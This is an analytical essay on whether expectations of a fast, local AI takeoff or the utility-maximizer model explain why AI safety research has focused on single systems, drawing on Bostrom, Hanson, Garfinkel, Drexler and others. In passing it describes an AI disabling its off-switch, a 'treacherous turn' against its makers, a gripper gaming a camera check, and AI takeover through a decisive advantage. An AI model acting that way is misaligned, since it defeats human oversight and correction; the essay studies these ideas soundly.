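# Did expectations of a fast local takeoff cause AI safety's focus on single systems?

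## What single-system focus and local takeoff mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of the people who built the field feared harms as large as human extinction. Yet most of their technical work was on the much narrower problem of making one AI system do what one person or team wants, which is the usual form of what researchers call the alignment problem. This work mostly left out the other AIs, companies and governments around that system. One well-known explanation is that the field's founders expected a single project to quickly get so far ahead of everyone else that nothing outside it would matter much.

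Two small institutions did much to set AI safety's early agenda. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page, and describes its mission as developing formal tools for designing and analysing general-purpose AI systems to make them safer. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that studied threats to humanity's future, including AI. Sandberg (2024) recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, from its founding in 2005 to its closure in 2024.

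The focus on single systems got a precise vocabulary fairly late, in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they label each case by the number of people, then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person, or an institution united enough to act as one, delegates a task to one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions delegate to many systems, and the mixed cases fall in between. Critch and Krueger judged that much of the technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt primarily with the single/single case.

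More recent papers say the same. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, says that most current methods are designed for one powerful system, including the standard technique of training a model on human ratings of its answers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) says that researchers still typically treat alignment as a property of an individual system. None of these writers tested the claim by counting papers, and all of them want more attention to groups of AIs, so they have some interest in finding a gap. Still, they know the literature, and their agreement is decent evidence that the focus is real.

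They agree less about its cause. Tomašev and colleagues trace it to an assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task people routinely do, will arrive as one monolithic system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical reasons. Groups of advanced AIs were rare until recently, and even a single one presents many unsolved problems. Critch and Krueger's guess is close to the second reason, that the single/single case is conceptually simpler and getting a machine to do what even one human wants is already hard.

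### Four questions about takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who argue for a "fast" or "slow" takeoff often mean different things, which is why *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects the definitions in use. People conflate at least four questions in these arguments.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with fast ones taking minutes to days, moderate ones months to years, and slow ones decades or centuries. These categories don't specify the shape of the curve. A three-day takeoff and a thirty-year one could follow the same curve, stretched over different lengths of time.

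Whether a takeoff comes in jumps is a separate question from how fast it is. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it would have taken to produce the same gain. Barnett inverted this idea and called a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress. A slow takeoff can include a big jump, for example if a laboratory makes twelve years' worth of progress in one week and then nobody improves on the result for two decades. A takeoff can also be very quick without any jump, if an ability doubles every month for two years, exactly on its trend.

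Much of the literature nonetheless says "slow" where it means "continuous". One writer objected in a post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. The usage comes largely from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 proposed a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Any other takeoff is fast. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in the recent past, so the test is whether the world has a few years of extraordinary growth before growth reaches 100 percent a year.

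The test is checkable, but it doesn't track very closely how smoothly the technology advances. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.2 and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays at 100. Total output in successive years is then 100.2, 102, 120 and 300. The AI part stays on trend throughout, yet output more than doubles in the last year with no four-year doubling before it, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast.

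When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the test in 2021, Yudkowsky objected instead to Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff as a jump in annual growth from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent until everyone suddenly died, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from affecting the economic figures before then. He was still happy to bet against a four-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling.

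In a local takeoff, or "foom", one project that starts out small outgrows the rest of the world combined. The mechanism Yudkowsky originally proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design of AI and each gain helps to produce the next. In a distributed takeoff, many projects and the wider economy advance together. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, has argued that AI could have the world economy doubling within months, but he doubted that one project would outgrow all the others. A takeoff can be very fast without being local. If a hundred firms sold each other every improvement as soon as they found it, all of them might double their output every month without any one pulling ahead. A local takeoff can also be slow, since a secretive state programme might need thirty years to outgrow everyone else.

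Whether takeoff is local depends a good deal on whether the leading project can keep what it learns to itself. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman contrasts a world where AI advances are sold on the market, so that anyone with capital can catch up, with one where they stay inside the project that made them. He adds that secrecy may not hold because ideas leak, and that even a firm that guards its algorithms may earn the most by renting out the AI that runs on them.

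An outcome is unipolar if one actor ends up with decisive power and multipolar if several do. Whether takeoff is local doesn't settle which of these follows. Hoffman describes how smooth progress could still end with one winner, for instance if a slightly stronger AI finds that it would gain more than it lost by conquering its rivals one by one. A local takeoff could also end with several powerful actors, if one project leapt ahead of the whole world and then sold copies of its system. Critch and Krueger expect strong pressures toward multipolar outcomes because outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, its makers may quarrel over how to use it, and other laboratories will try to reproduce it.

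It is also unclear what counts as a single system. Hoffman treats agents that share the same goals as one agent, so a million identical copies might count as one, while Hammond and colleagues see the ease of copying software as a reason to study AIs in groups. Takeoff speed doesn't determine the number of systems either. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) uses a table to classify takeoffs as slow or fast and as unipolar or multipolar, and tells stories of catastrophe for both slow and fast multipolar takeoffs.

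### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom calls the extreme unipolar case a "singleton", which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005; published in a journal in 2006) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

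Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, and a moral code that everyone follows because those who follow it favour one another. A singleton may contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. So someone could expect a singleton and have no opinion about takeoff, or expect one to grow out of treaties over a couple of centuries. A mention of a singleton in an early strategy paper therefore doesn't by itself show that its author expected foom.

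A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor take control of the world. An actor with such a lead might decline to use it, and a singleton such as a world republic could form without anyone having had one. Bostrom's note already describes a scenario that involves both, in which one agency gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up.

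### The utility maximizer

The second proposed cause of the focus on single systems is the practice of modelling AI as a utility maximizer, which has no inherent connection to takeoff. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. A utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome given that action.

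Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers today. If it leaves its off-switch alone, there is an 80 percent chance that it delivers ten parcels and a 20 percent chance that its owner turns it off before it delivers any. The expected number is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. If it first spends time disabling the switch, it will certainly deliver nine, so a robot that maximizes expected utility disables the switch. The owner's wishes affect its utility only through their effect on the number of parcels delivered.

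Few people think that real systems explicitly contain such a function. The usual assumption is weaker. It holds that sufficiently advanced agents will behave as though they had utility functions, whether or not anyone built one in. Hoffman lists this among the premises he takes largely from *Superintelligence*. The model is relevant to the present question because it has one agent with one function, and everyone else, human or machine, enters the calculation as part of what makes outcomes more or less likely.

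### Accident, misuse and structure

A focus on single systems might leave out structural risk, which arises from the way a technology changes the situation and incentives people face. People who write about AI policy had often sorted the dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended (such as a self-driving car misreading the road), and misuse, where someone uses it for bad ends (such as forging a video to disrupt an election). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk as a third category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*.

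Their historical example is Europe's railway system in 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped start and widen the First World War. Historians still argue about how much it mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war while running as their designers intended, without anyone misusing them.

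Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such cases, changing any one agent's behaviour would barely change the danger. Critch's stories have this form. In one of them, companies adopt software that automates management because those that don't fall behind. Eventually the automated firms trade mainly with each other and gradually use up what humans need to live. He then retells the story with different firms and banks taking the crucial steps, and it ends the same way.

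The three categories overlap. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit. The same death can therefore count as a technical failure or a product of incentives, depending on how far back one traces the causes. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a further perspective on risk, to use alongside the other two.

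### Three explanations and how to test them

The takeoff diagnosis is that single-system focus came from expecting a fast local takeoff, after which everything would depend on the character of one AI. The maximizer diagnosis is that it came from modelling AI as a utility maximizer, which focuses attention on one agent and its goal regardless of how fast a takeoff one expects. The prerequisite view is that the focus needs no special cause, because making a world of many systems safe first requires being able to align one.

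These explanations are about what caused the focus on single systems, which is easy to confuse with whether that focus was justified. A mistaken forecast could have led the field to a sensible choice of problem, and there could be a sound argument for the choice that nobody had in mind when making it. More than one explanation can also be true, for different people or to different degrees.

Nobody can rerun history without the forecast of a fast local takeoff, so the evidence is indirect. The most obvious evidence is the reasons people gave at the time. These deserve weight, especially where an author says outright that the choice of problem depends on a belief about takeoff. But people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, and they sometimes come up with reasons after they have chosen.

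People who held one belief without the other are more informative. If expecting foom kept researchers on single systems, those who expected a distributed takeoff should have tended to work on something else. If they studied single systems anyway, expecting foom can't have been necessary for that focus, though it may still have influenced those who did expect it. The same check works for the maximizer model if some researchers dropped it but kept working on the same problem.

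Timing is also evidence, though it calls for more caution. If expectations of a local takeoff caused the focus on single systems, work on structural risk and on groups of AIs should have grown only after confidence in a local takeoff weakened. But other things changed in the same years. For example, groups of AI agents became common enough to study, and Hammond and colleagues say their earlier rarity is part of why such groups were neglected.

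## The case that expecting a fast local takeoff caused the focus

If one project is about to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, nobody outside it, including courts, competitors and governments, will be able to correct its mistakes. The future then depends mostly on what the project's AI was like when it began to improve. A researcher who expects this has a good reason to work on the design of that one system, and much less reason to study how it will deal with other AIs, because no other AI will be strong enough to matter. According to the takeoff diagnosis, AI safety's founders reasoned roughly this way, and those who joined later adopted their choice of problem.

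### Hanson's argument from organizations

Robin Hanson stated this mechanism most clearly in 2017, nine years after his debate with Yudkowsky. He asked why anyone outside an AI project should care whether it keeps control of its system.

Hanson started with ordinary organizations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and he would say smarter too, yet none of them has destroyed the world so far. Founders have good reason to keep control of their organizations, because if they fail, they lose what they put in, and others may sue them or retaliate. Outsiders can therefore mostly ignore how an organization runs internally. When a firm goes wrong, they can take it to court, stop dealing with it, or shut it out of political coalitions. They don't need to approve its actions in advance or understand its motives.

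AI will give organizations new internal structures to choose from, and Hanson agreed that anyone who adopts them should watch for new ways of losing control. But he saw no reason for everyone else to worry decades ahead, before anyone knew what the systems would look like.

Foom was his main exception. In his version, a small team finds a big improvement to the architecture of its AI, and the improved system helps the team find several more. Within hours to months, the team and its AI are better than the rest of the world put together at some key task, such as stealing resources or innovating, even though everyone else is also innovating and guarding against theft. If that can happen, law, competition, social norms and politics may all fail to restrain the system, and safety depends more on whether it was designed safely to begin with.

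Hanson was arguing about whether to work on AI risk now, not whether to study one system or many. His argument supports the claim that takeoff expectations caused the focus only if we assume that people who believed in foom chose their research problem because of that belief. He also allowed for a second motive, the wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. He thought this would be very hard and not obviously worth doing, since every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to the next.

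In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson explained why foom would force people to start preparing so early. He imagined that the average forecast puts human-level AI two centuries away. If it could arrive all at once, with no warning, the chance that it arrives next year is about half a percent, which he thought was high enough that somebody should be preparing. If progress instead consists of many small steps, the arrival date might be 10 percent earlier or later than the average, and the chance that it arrives next year is close to zero.

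Hanson thinks progress comes mostly from small improvements. He points to records of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. On this view, building a research field for AI safety now is like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

That comparison depends heavily on his forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. Collier reported in *More Was Possible* that, by September 2025, AI safety researchers broadly agreed that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence would arrive soon if progress continued at its current rate. If they are right, people have a reason to start immediately even if foom is very unlikely.

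### What a 30-day lead is worth

A small project could outgrow everyone even when its competitors are only weeks behind, if growth is fast enough. If two projects follow the same growth curve 30 days apart, and ability doubles every *T* days, the leader is 2^(30/*T*) times as able as the follower.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 times |
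| 30 days | 2 times |
| One week | about 20 times |
| One day | about 1.07 billion times |

The leader in the last row is no cleverer than the leader in the first, and it grows no faster than its rival. Both projects may have doubled annually for years, with the leader about 6 percent ahead. If daily doubling begins at a certain level of ability, the leader reaches that level a month early and completes thirty doublings before the follower starts its first. So someone who expects a very fast takeoff has some reason to expect a local one too.

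The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats ability as one quantity and assumes that a project a billion times more able has something like a billion times more power. It also compares the leader with a single rival, whereas a local takeoff means outgrowing everyone combined. Against a thousand equal rivals, all 30 days behind, a leader whose ability doubles daily still has about a million times their combined ability, but one whose ability doubles weekly has only about 2 percent of it.

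Growth could also reach a limit. If it stops after ten doublings, the leader reaches about a thousand times its starting ability on day 10, and the follower catches up on day 40. From day 10 to day 30, the leader has a thousandfold advantage over a rival that hasn't begun its own takeoff. It is hard to say whether twenty days is long enough to do anything irreversible.

People who think AI could far surpass humans sometimes point out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, a million minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's would need about 20 megawatts, or roughly $1,000 worth of electricity an hour. This suggests that AI could become much more capable than humans, but it doesn't show that a million such minds would act together as one agent.

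Leaks make the biggest difference. If capability doubles daily and the follower can copy whatever the leader had three days ago, the leader is only 8 times as capable. With a one-day delay, it is twice as capable. Selling access to the newest system would shrink the gap further, although the leader could still cut its customers off.

Hanson relies on considerations like these to argue that foom is unlikely because it needs three rare things together: a very lumpy advance, a technique that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technique that one project keeps secret for long. The table suggests one weakness in this argument, since a secret only has to last a few weeks if ability doubles daily.

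### Which conclusions need a jump

If expecting a fast local takeoff caused the focus on single systems, the classic arguments for that focus should weaken without the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, checked this for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found that several of the main steps in its argument depend on such a jump.

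A sudden jump in one system's capabilities would support the claim that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which requires being far ahead of the next-best system. It would also support the claim that developers can't solve alignment by trial and error, and the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. Without a jump, people would probably see some weaker systems attempt this and fail.

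All of this favours the takeoff diagnosis, but Adamczewski also found that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the assumption of a discontinuity and still saw misalignment as the main source of danger. They argued that misaligned AIs, spread through the economy, could gradually stop human values from shaping the future. This would require AIs far more capable than humans, but no single AI would have to be far ahead of the others. Other writers had moved to dangers that don't involve alignment, such as misuse or war between great powers. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

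A year later, in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI, said that the classic arguments tend to presuppose what he called the "brain in a box" scenario. In this scenario, AI has little effect on the world for some time, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system with roughly human abilities. Most of the published debate was about whether such a system would then quickly become superintelligent. Garfinkel thought that people had paid much less attention to whether it would appear so suddenly.

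He contrasted this with a world in which AI learns to do a few more human tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. The first AI that can do everything a person can would then arrive among many other very capable systems, and might already be far better than people at most tasks. Developers would have seen milder versions of the safety problems by then. Garfinkel's example was a simulated robotic gripper that learned to appear to touch an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. He expected people to learn from failures like this, and to have better AI tools for checking other AIs by the time the stakes were high.

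Howie Lempel asked whether a jump might come later, when one system contributes more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel replied that a system could only reach that position if some big jump had already happened. This isn't quite right, because if growth becomes fast enough, a month's lead on a smooth curve can have the same result. But growth would have to become extremely fast before rivals had time to copy the leader. Garfinkel gave at least a one-in-three chance that the pace of change eventually becomes radically faster, and less than 5 percent that the transition to that pace takes two years or less. He put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10 percent, and warned that his numbers weren't robust.

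Collier made a related argument in her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thinks this proposal follows from their belief that the danger will be a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. She also thinks their claim that humanity gets only one attempt at alignment depends on a fast takeoff. She expects people to get more than one attempt if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick.

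Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff, but Collier disagrees. His denial counts somewhat against the takeoff diagnosis, which is mainly supposed to explain his reasoning. Still, he could be wrong about what his arguments need, or he may have first reached his view through foom and since found other reasons for it.

### People who say what foom did to their priorities

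More direct evidence comes from people who describe how their beliefs about takeoff affected their own plans. One member of the effective altruism movement wrote that they had believed for years in a fast takeoff and therefore in a unipolar world. Under that model, the fairly clear priorities were to get the leading laboratories concerned about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, since there would be only one try.

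The writer had since become at least half persuaded that takeoff would be slow and the world multipolar, and was much less sure what to do in that case. A rigorous solution to alignment seemed less necessary to them, and they worried much more about races to the bottom and about powerful companies capturing governments.

This is close to what the takeoff diagnosis predicts, and it comes from someone who has held both beliefs. But the change was smaller than the original list suggests. In the discussion that followed, the writer still counted technical safety work among the top priorities. They now thought the best technical work was more on neural networks and less on the abstract theory of agents, and they expected it to be easier because there would be more than one try. So for this person, giving up foom changed how much the single-system problem mattered and which version of it to study,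 but didn't remove the problem.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, still expects a sharp takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he wrote that a decade or two earlier, people fairly commonly discussed a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He thinks a new kind of AI, different from today's language models, could need frighteningly little computing power, and very little further research to get from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. He concludes that people should work out technical alignment and sandbox testing protocols before that kind of AI seems relevant at all. This is the reasoning Hanson described, and Byrnes accepts its premise. But he has also argued that alignment research is a top priority under slow takeoff, so his expectations about speed may not be why he keeps working on it.

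The classic arguments had a practical effect. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that published the Garfinkel interview, says that arguments for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars of philanthropic spending and many career changes. Garfinkel found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first came across them.

He went to work on AI governance, though, which points to a gap in the mechanism. If one project is going to end up with all the power, it matters a great deal who runs it, whether its leaders listen to warnings, and whether governments can reach it in time. Expecting foom gives people a reason to care about one project, but it doesn't by itself show that the design of that project's AI is the most useful thing to study, rather than the people and institutions around it before takeoff.

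### Reasons for urgency without foom

Wei Dai replied to Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in August 2017 and posted later. It lists four reasons for urgency that don't require one AI to take over the world.

Dai's first reason is that property rights may not survive once AIs are much more capable than humans, even if the intelligence explosion is global. The second is that aligned values are an extra and probably expensive design constraint, so aligned AIs may never catch up if the first human-level AIs to reach the market aren't aligned. The third is that AIs' share of the economy could grow slowly on their timescale but quickly on ours, which would leave little time to solve alignment before human values controlled only a small part of the future. The last is that superintelligent AIs could manipulate people's beliefs and values. Dai couldn't see how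 people could protect their minds from this without an equally capable AI on their side.

The reply seriously weakens the claim that only a fast local takeoff could justify early work on alignment. It also shows how someone can imagine a world full of competing AIs and still want a solution for one system. Dai's final reason calls for an AI aligned with a single person, as a defence against all the others.

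Hanson answered that people should still be tempted to wait. He argued that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, and that resources saved today will achieve more later, when everyone knows more. He made an exception for foom because it gives few visible signs that it is coming. Another participant compared alignment to general relativity, which fifty Einsteins wouldn't have invented fifty times as fast. Someone else agreed and believed that this was the most common view among people at MIRI. If so, MIRI's researchers had a reason to start early that would apply even in a distributed takeoff.

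An argument from the same discussion strengthens the takeoff diagnosis. Suppose that foom and its absence are equally likely, and that without foom there will be enough warning to attract ten times as much funding. It then makes sense to spend today's money on the foom scenario, because later, more reluctant donors can handle the other one. If ten times the funding makes each extra dollar a tenth as useful, preparing for foom is the better use of money whenever its probability is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. That is near the upper end of the probability Garfinkel allowed for a large jump. So foom could have shaped people's priorities even if they didn't think it likely, although Dai pointed out that money wasn't the main constraint on alignment work.

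Some of Hanson's later critics concede that speed matters. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one writer agrees that rapid capability gain is a key part of the scenario in which AI destroys humanity. The writer compares each new AI capability to a Manhattan Project incident in which the physicist Richard Feynman warned laboratories that they were storing too much uranium too close together. The world was lucky that Feynman noticed and that a chain reaction there wouldn't have spread to the atmosphere. This argument would hold even if no project outgrew all the others, as long as an accident could happen faster than people could respond.

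### Whether foom caused the focus or only justified it

Dai at first read Hanson as claiming to explain why people were worried. Hanson replied that by "main reason for concern" he meant the best arguments, and that he wasn't trying to categorize anyone's motivations. (Dai pointed out that this hadn't been clear, because Hanson's original post included a Twitter poll about motives.) So even if Hanson's argument is entirely correct, it shows only that foom would justify the focus on a single system's design, not that anyone chose that focus because of foom.

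After separating the arguments, Adamczewski was also unsure which of them motivated people, and he asked those in the field to clarify this.

To show that the forecast caused the focus, and didn't only justify it, one must explain how a few people's expectations shaped what a whole field works on. Collier supplies part of the explanation. She calls Yudkowsky inarguably the founder of AI safety and thinks it likely that most people in the field chose it because of him in some way. If the founders picked their problem because they expected a fast local takeoff, newcomers could have learned the problem without ever considering the forecast. Garfinkel's experience suggests that ideas passed on this way would leave little written evidence. He found very little written argument for the brain-in-a-box scenario and learned most of the case for it from conversations.

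The account also has to explain why the focus on single systems continued after belief in foom declined. Hanson said in 2019 that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the scenario over time, but that he hadn't heard as many substitute reasons for starting early. Yet the examples of single-system research that Hammond and colleagues cite run from 2012 to 2024. This persistence fits two explanations equally well. The field may have carried on from habit, with tools and training it had acquired under the old forecast, or the forecast may never have mattered much to the choice of problem.

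By the 2020s, developers also had a commercial reason to work on single systems. A company about to release a model needs it to behave well, whatever its staff believe about takeoff. Tomašev and colleagues note that developers now routinely use single-system methods on language models.

Tomašev and colleagues come close to blaming the expectation of a fast local takeoff when they say that these methods would be appropriate if AGI first emerged as an individual agent from one institution. But they blame the assumption that AGI will be one system, and they don't say that it will arrive fast. They propose that AGI could instead be a "patchwork", a network of weaker agents that together can do what none of them can do alone. They think this could emerge gradually, or quite suddenly if someone introduced a better program for dividing tasks among the agents. Researchers could therefore expect a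 sudden takeoff and still study groups of AIs, as long as they didn't assume that a single agent would take off.

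## The case that the utility-maximizer picture caused the focus

A researcher who expects slow, steady progress may still picture the end result as one agent with one goal. According to the maximizer diagnosis, this picture caused the focus on single systems.

The fullest statement of the diagnosis is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. Drexler argues that studies of superintelligence have typically treated AI as the mind of a "rational utility-directed agent", a model that began as an idealized account of how people make decisions. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he said more simply that the intelligent systems we know are actors like ourselves, and that if we abstract from them heavily enough, we end up with rational, utility-directed agents.

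The abstraction drops the contents of a human mind, such as its particular values and limits, but keeps its role of guiding one actor's decisions. Drexler thinks that people who put AI in this "mind-shaped slot" also tend to assume that it will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, improve by modifying itself and pursue goals in the world. Self-driving cars show that much of this is optional. A car doesn't have to learn from its own trips, because its manufacturer can pool data from the whole fleet, train a new version and install it in every car. With N cars, experience accumulates N times as fast, and each car's share of the training cost falls to 1/N.

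Drexler says that AI safety researchers, too, have typically modelled advanced AI as discrete, general-purpose systems with little internal structure. But he also says that the prospect of rapid recursive improvement motivated their research. So even on his account, expectations of takeoff may have drawn people to the subject, while the agent model shaped the kind of system they imagined takeoff would produce.

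### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's alternative is "comprehensive AI services", in which many AI systems each perform limited tasks for a client. His standard example is a superhuman translator, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but would only turn one text into another and then stop. Modelling it as an agent with preferences about the future of the world would add little.

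On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services on request. One system might interpret what the client wants, others propose designs, and others criticize the designs, test them or predict whether people would approve. AI research also consists of separate tasks, such as designing chips and searching for better training algorithms. Automating these one after another could produce recursive improvement, possibly very fast, without any system that rewrites itself. Together, these systems could build a self-improving general agent, but recursive improvement could begin without one.

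This separates two things that the foom scenario combines: explosive progress and a single agent responsible for it. It also mentions safety measures that make little sense for a lone superintelligence, such as asking one AI to criticize a competitor's plan.

The dangers look different too. Drexler lists bad actors who use AI services to do harm, applications that please the people they damage, and services that interact in ways nobody intended. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) adds one that it says Drexler doesn't specifically discuss. AI services may be better at measurable tasks, such as getting more clicks for a website, than at vague ones, such as giving its users something of real value. They would then strengthen some of society's worst tendencies even if every service did exactly what its client asked.

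A weak point of the services model is that people may want agents with open-ended goals anyway. Drexler allows for this, and says that AIs built to make money, for example, present particularly difficult problems. His recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that AI development has matched his model, since today's "agentic" workflows mostly organize limited tasks. Many people do use AI this way, but some newer products fit the description less well, such as OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose agents that persist on a user's computer.

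### One agent and its environment

The utility-maximizer model may have kept people from studying groups of AIs because its standard mathematics represents only one agent.

In the usual formal model, an agent and its environment take turns. At step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ and a reward *r*ₜ. The agent uses everything it has seen so far to choose actions that maximize its expected total reward. The environment is just the probability of each response, P(*o*ₜ, *r*ₜ | history, *a*ₜ), so P covers everything outside the agent, including weather, customers, courts and rival AIs.

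Suppose two companies each let an AI run a fishing fleet on the same lake. One fleet's profit depends on what both fleets do:

| | Rival fishes lightly | Rival fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Fleet fishes lightly** | 6 | 2 |
| **Fleet fishes heavily** | 8 | 3 |

An AI that treats its rival as part of the environment needs only the probability *p* that the rival fishes lightly. Light fishing earns 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, and heavy fishing earns 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Heavy fishing earns 1 + *p* more, so the AI fishes heavily whatever *p* is. The other AI does the same calculation, so each company earns 3 when it could have earned 6 if both AIs had fished lightly.

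Both AIs do what their owners want, and inspecting either one alone would reveal nothing wrong. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes more generally that making each agent safe isn't enough to make a group of them safe. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that capable, aligned agents with almost the same objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes together.

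Adding more agents doesn't necessarily break the habit. Drexler points out that one can copy the loop for each new AI and put all the others in its environment, where they play the part that other people play for a human. (His complaint there is about how researchers imagine learning, but it applies equally well to safety.)

Still, this habit of studying one agent at a time doesn't amount to a prediction that there will be only one. The agent's environment could contain a billion rivals. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the same mathematics to many agents and applies it to the paperclip maximizer, a well-known imaginary AI that pursues paperclip production at everyone's expense. As the damage grows, the other agents gain more from stopping it, and charging it for the harm it causes can make further paperclips not worth producing. The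 charge fails if one superintelligent agent dominates all the others. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the danger of a single dominant AI comes from an assumption about power that the model's user has to add.

### Goals without a limit

The maximizer picture could also have led people to expect a single winner. An AI whose goal has no upper limit could use anything a rival controls, and the rival might interfere with its plans. The best-known version of this idea is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that most goals give an advanced AI reason to acquire resources.

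In a later essay on "open agencies", Drexler describes how this affects ideas about safety. He says the typical threat is a dominant agent with the wrong goals. The typical remedy, stated or implied, is a dominant agent (or an equivalent group) with the right goals, strong enough to suppress unaligned competitors everywhere. Someone who accepts both ideas has a clear reason to concentrate on one system's goals.

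But an AI with a motive to remove its rivals may not be able to do so. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's resources and value resources in proportion to their amount. Suppose also that a war would destroy 40 percent of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. An AI with probability *q* of winning can expect 0.6*q* of the original total from war and 0.5 from peace, so it gains by attacking only if *q* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Evenly matched AIs can expect just 0.3 each from a war, so neither has a reason to start one.

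An unlimited goal therefore leads to a forecast of one powerful system only if some AI also gets far enough ahead of the others. A fast local takeoff is an obvious way to get that lead, so this part of the maximizer diagnosis relies on the takeoff diagnosis.

Utility maximization doesn't guarantee an unlimited goal either. Drexler points out that an agent can count as a maximizer in the technical sense even if it never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he agrees that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would favour gaining resources and preserving itself, but he considers such goals a design choice. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading mathematical attempts to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power.

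But limiting the goal may not be enough. The delivery robot described earlier had a goal limited to one day's parcels and still did better by disabling its off-switch. Drexler himself would also have developers penalize a system for using resources and for side effects that matter to people.

### Groups that count as one agent

Two AIs that would both lose from a war might make a deal instead. If they reliably kept to it, an outsider might find it convenient to describe them as one agent with one goal. Someone who thinks this way can accept that there will be many AIs and still see no need to study them as a group.

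The idea draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as not being circular, it must choose as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The agent doesn't have to be one person or one machine, so the theorem also applies to a committee with consistent preferences.

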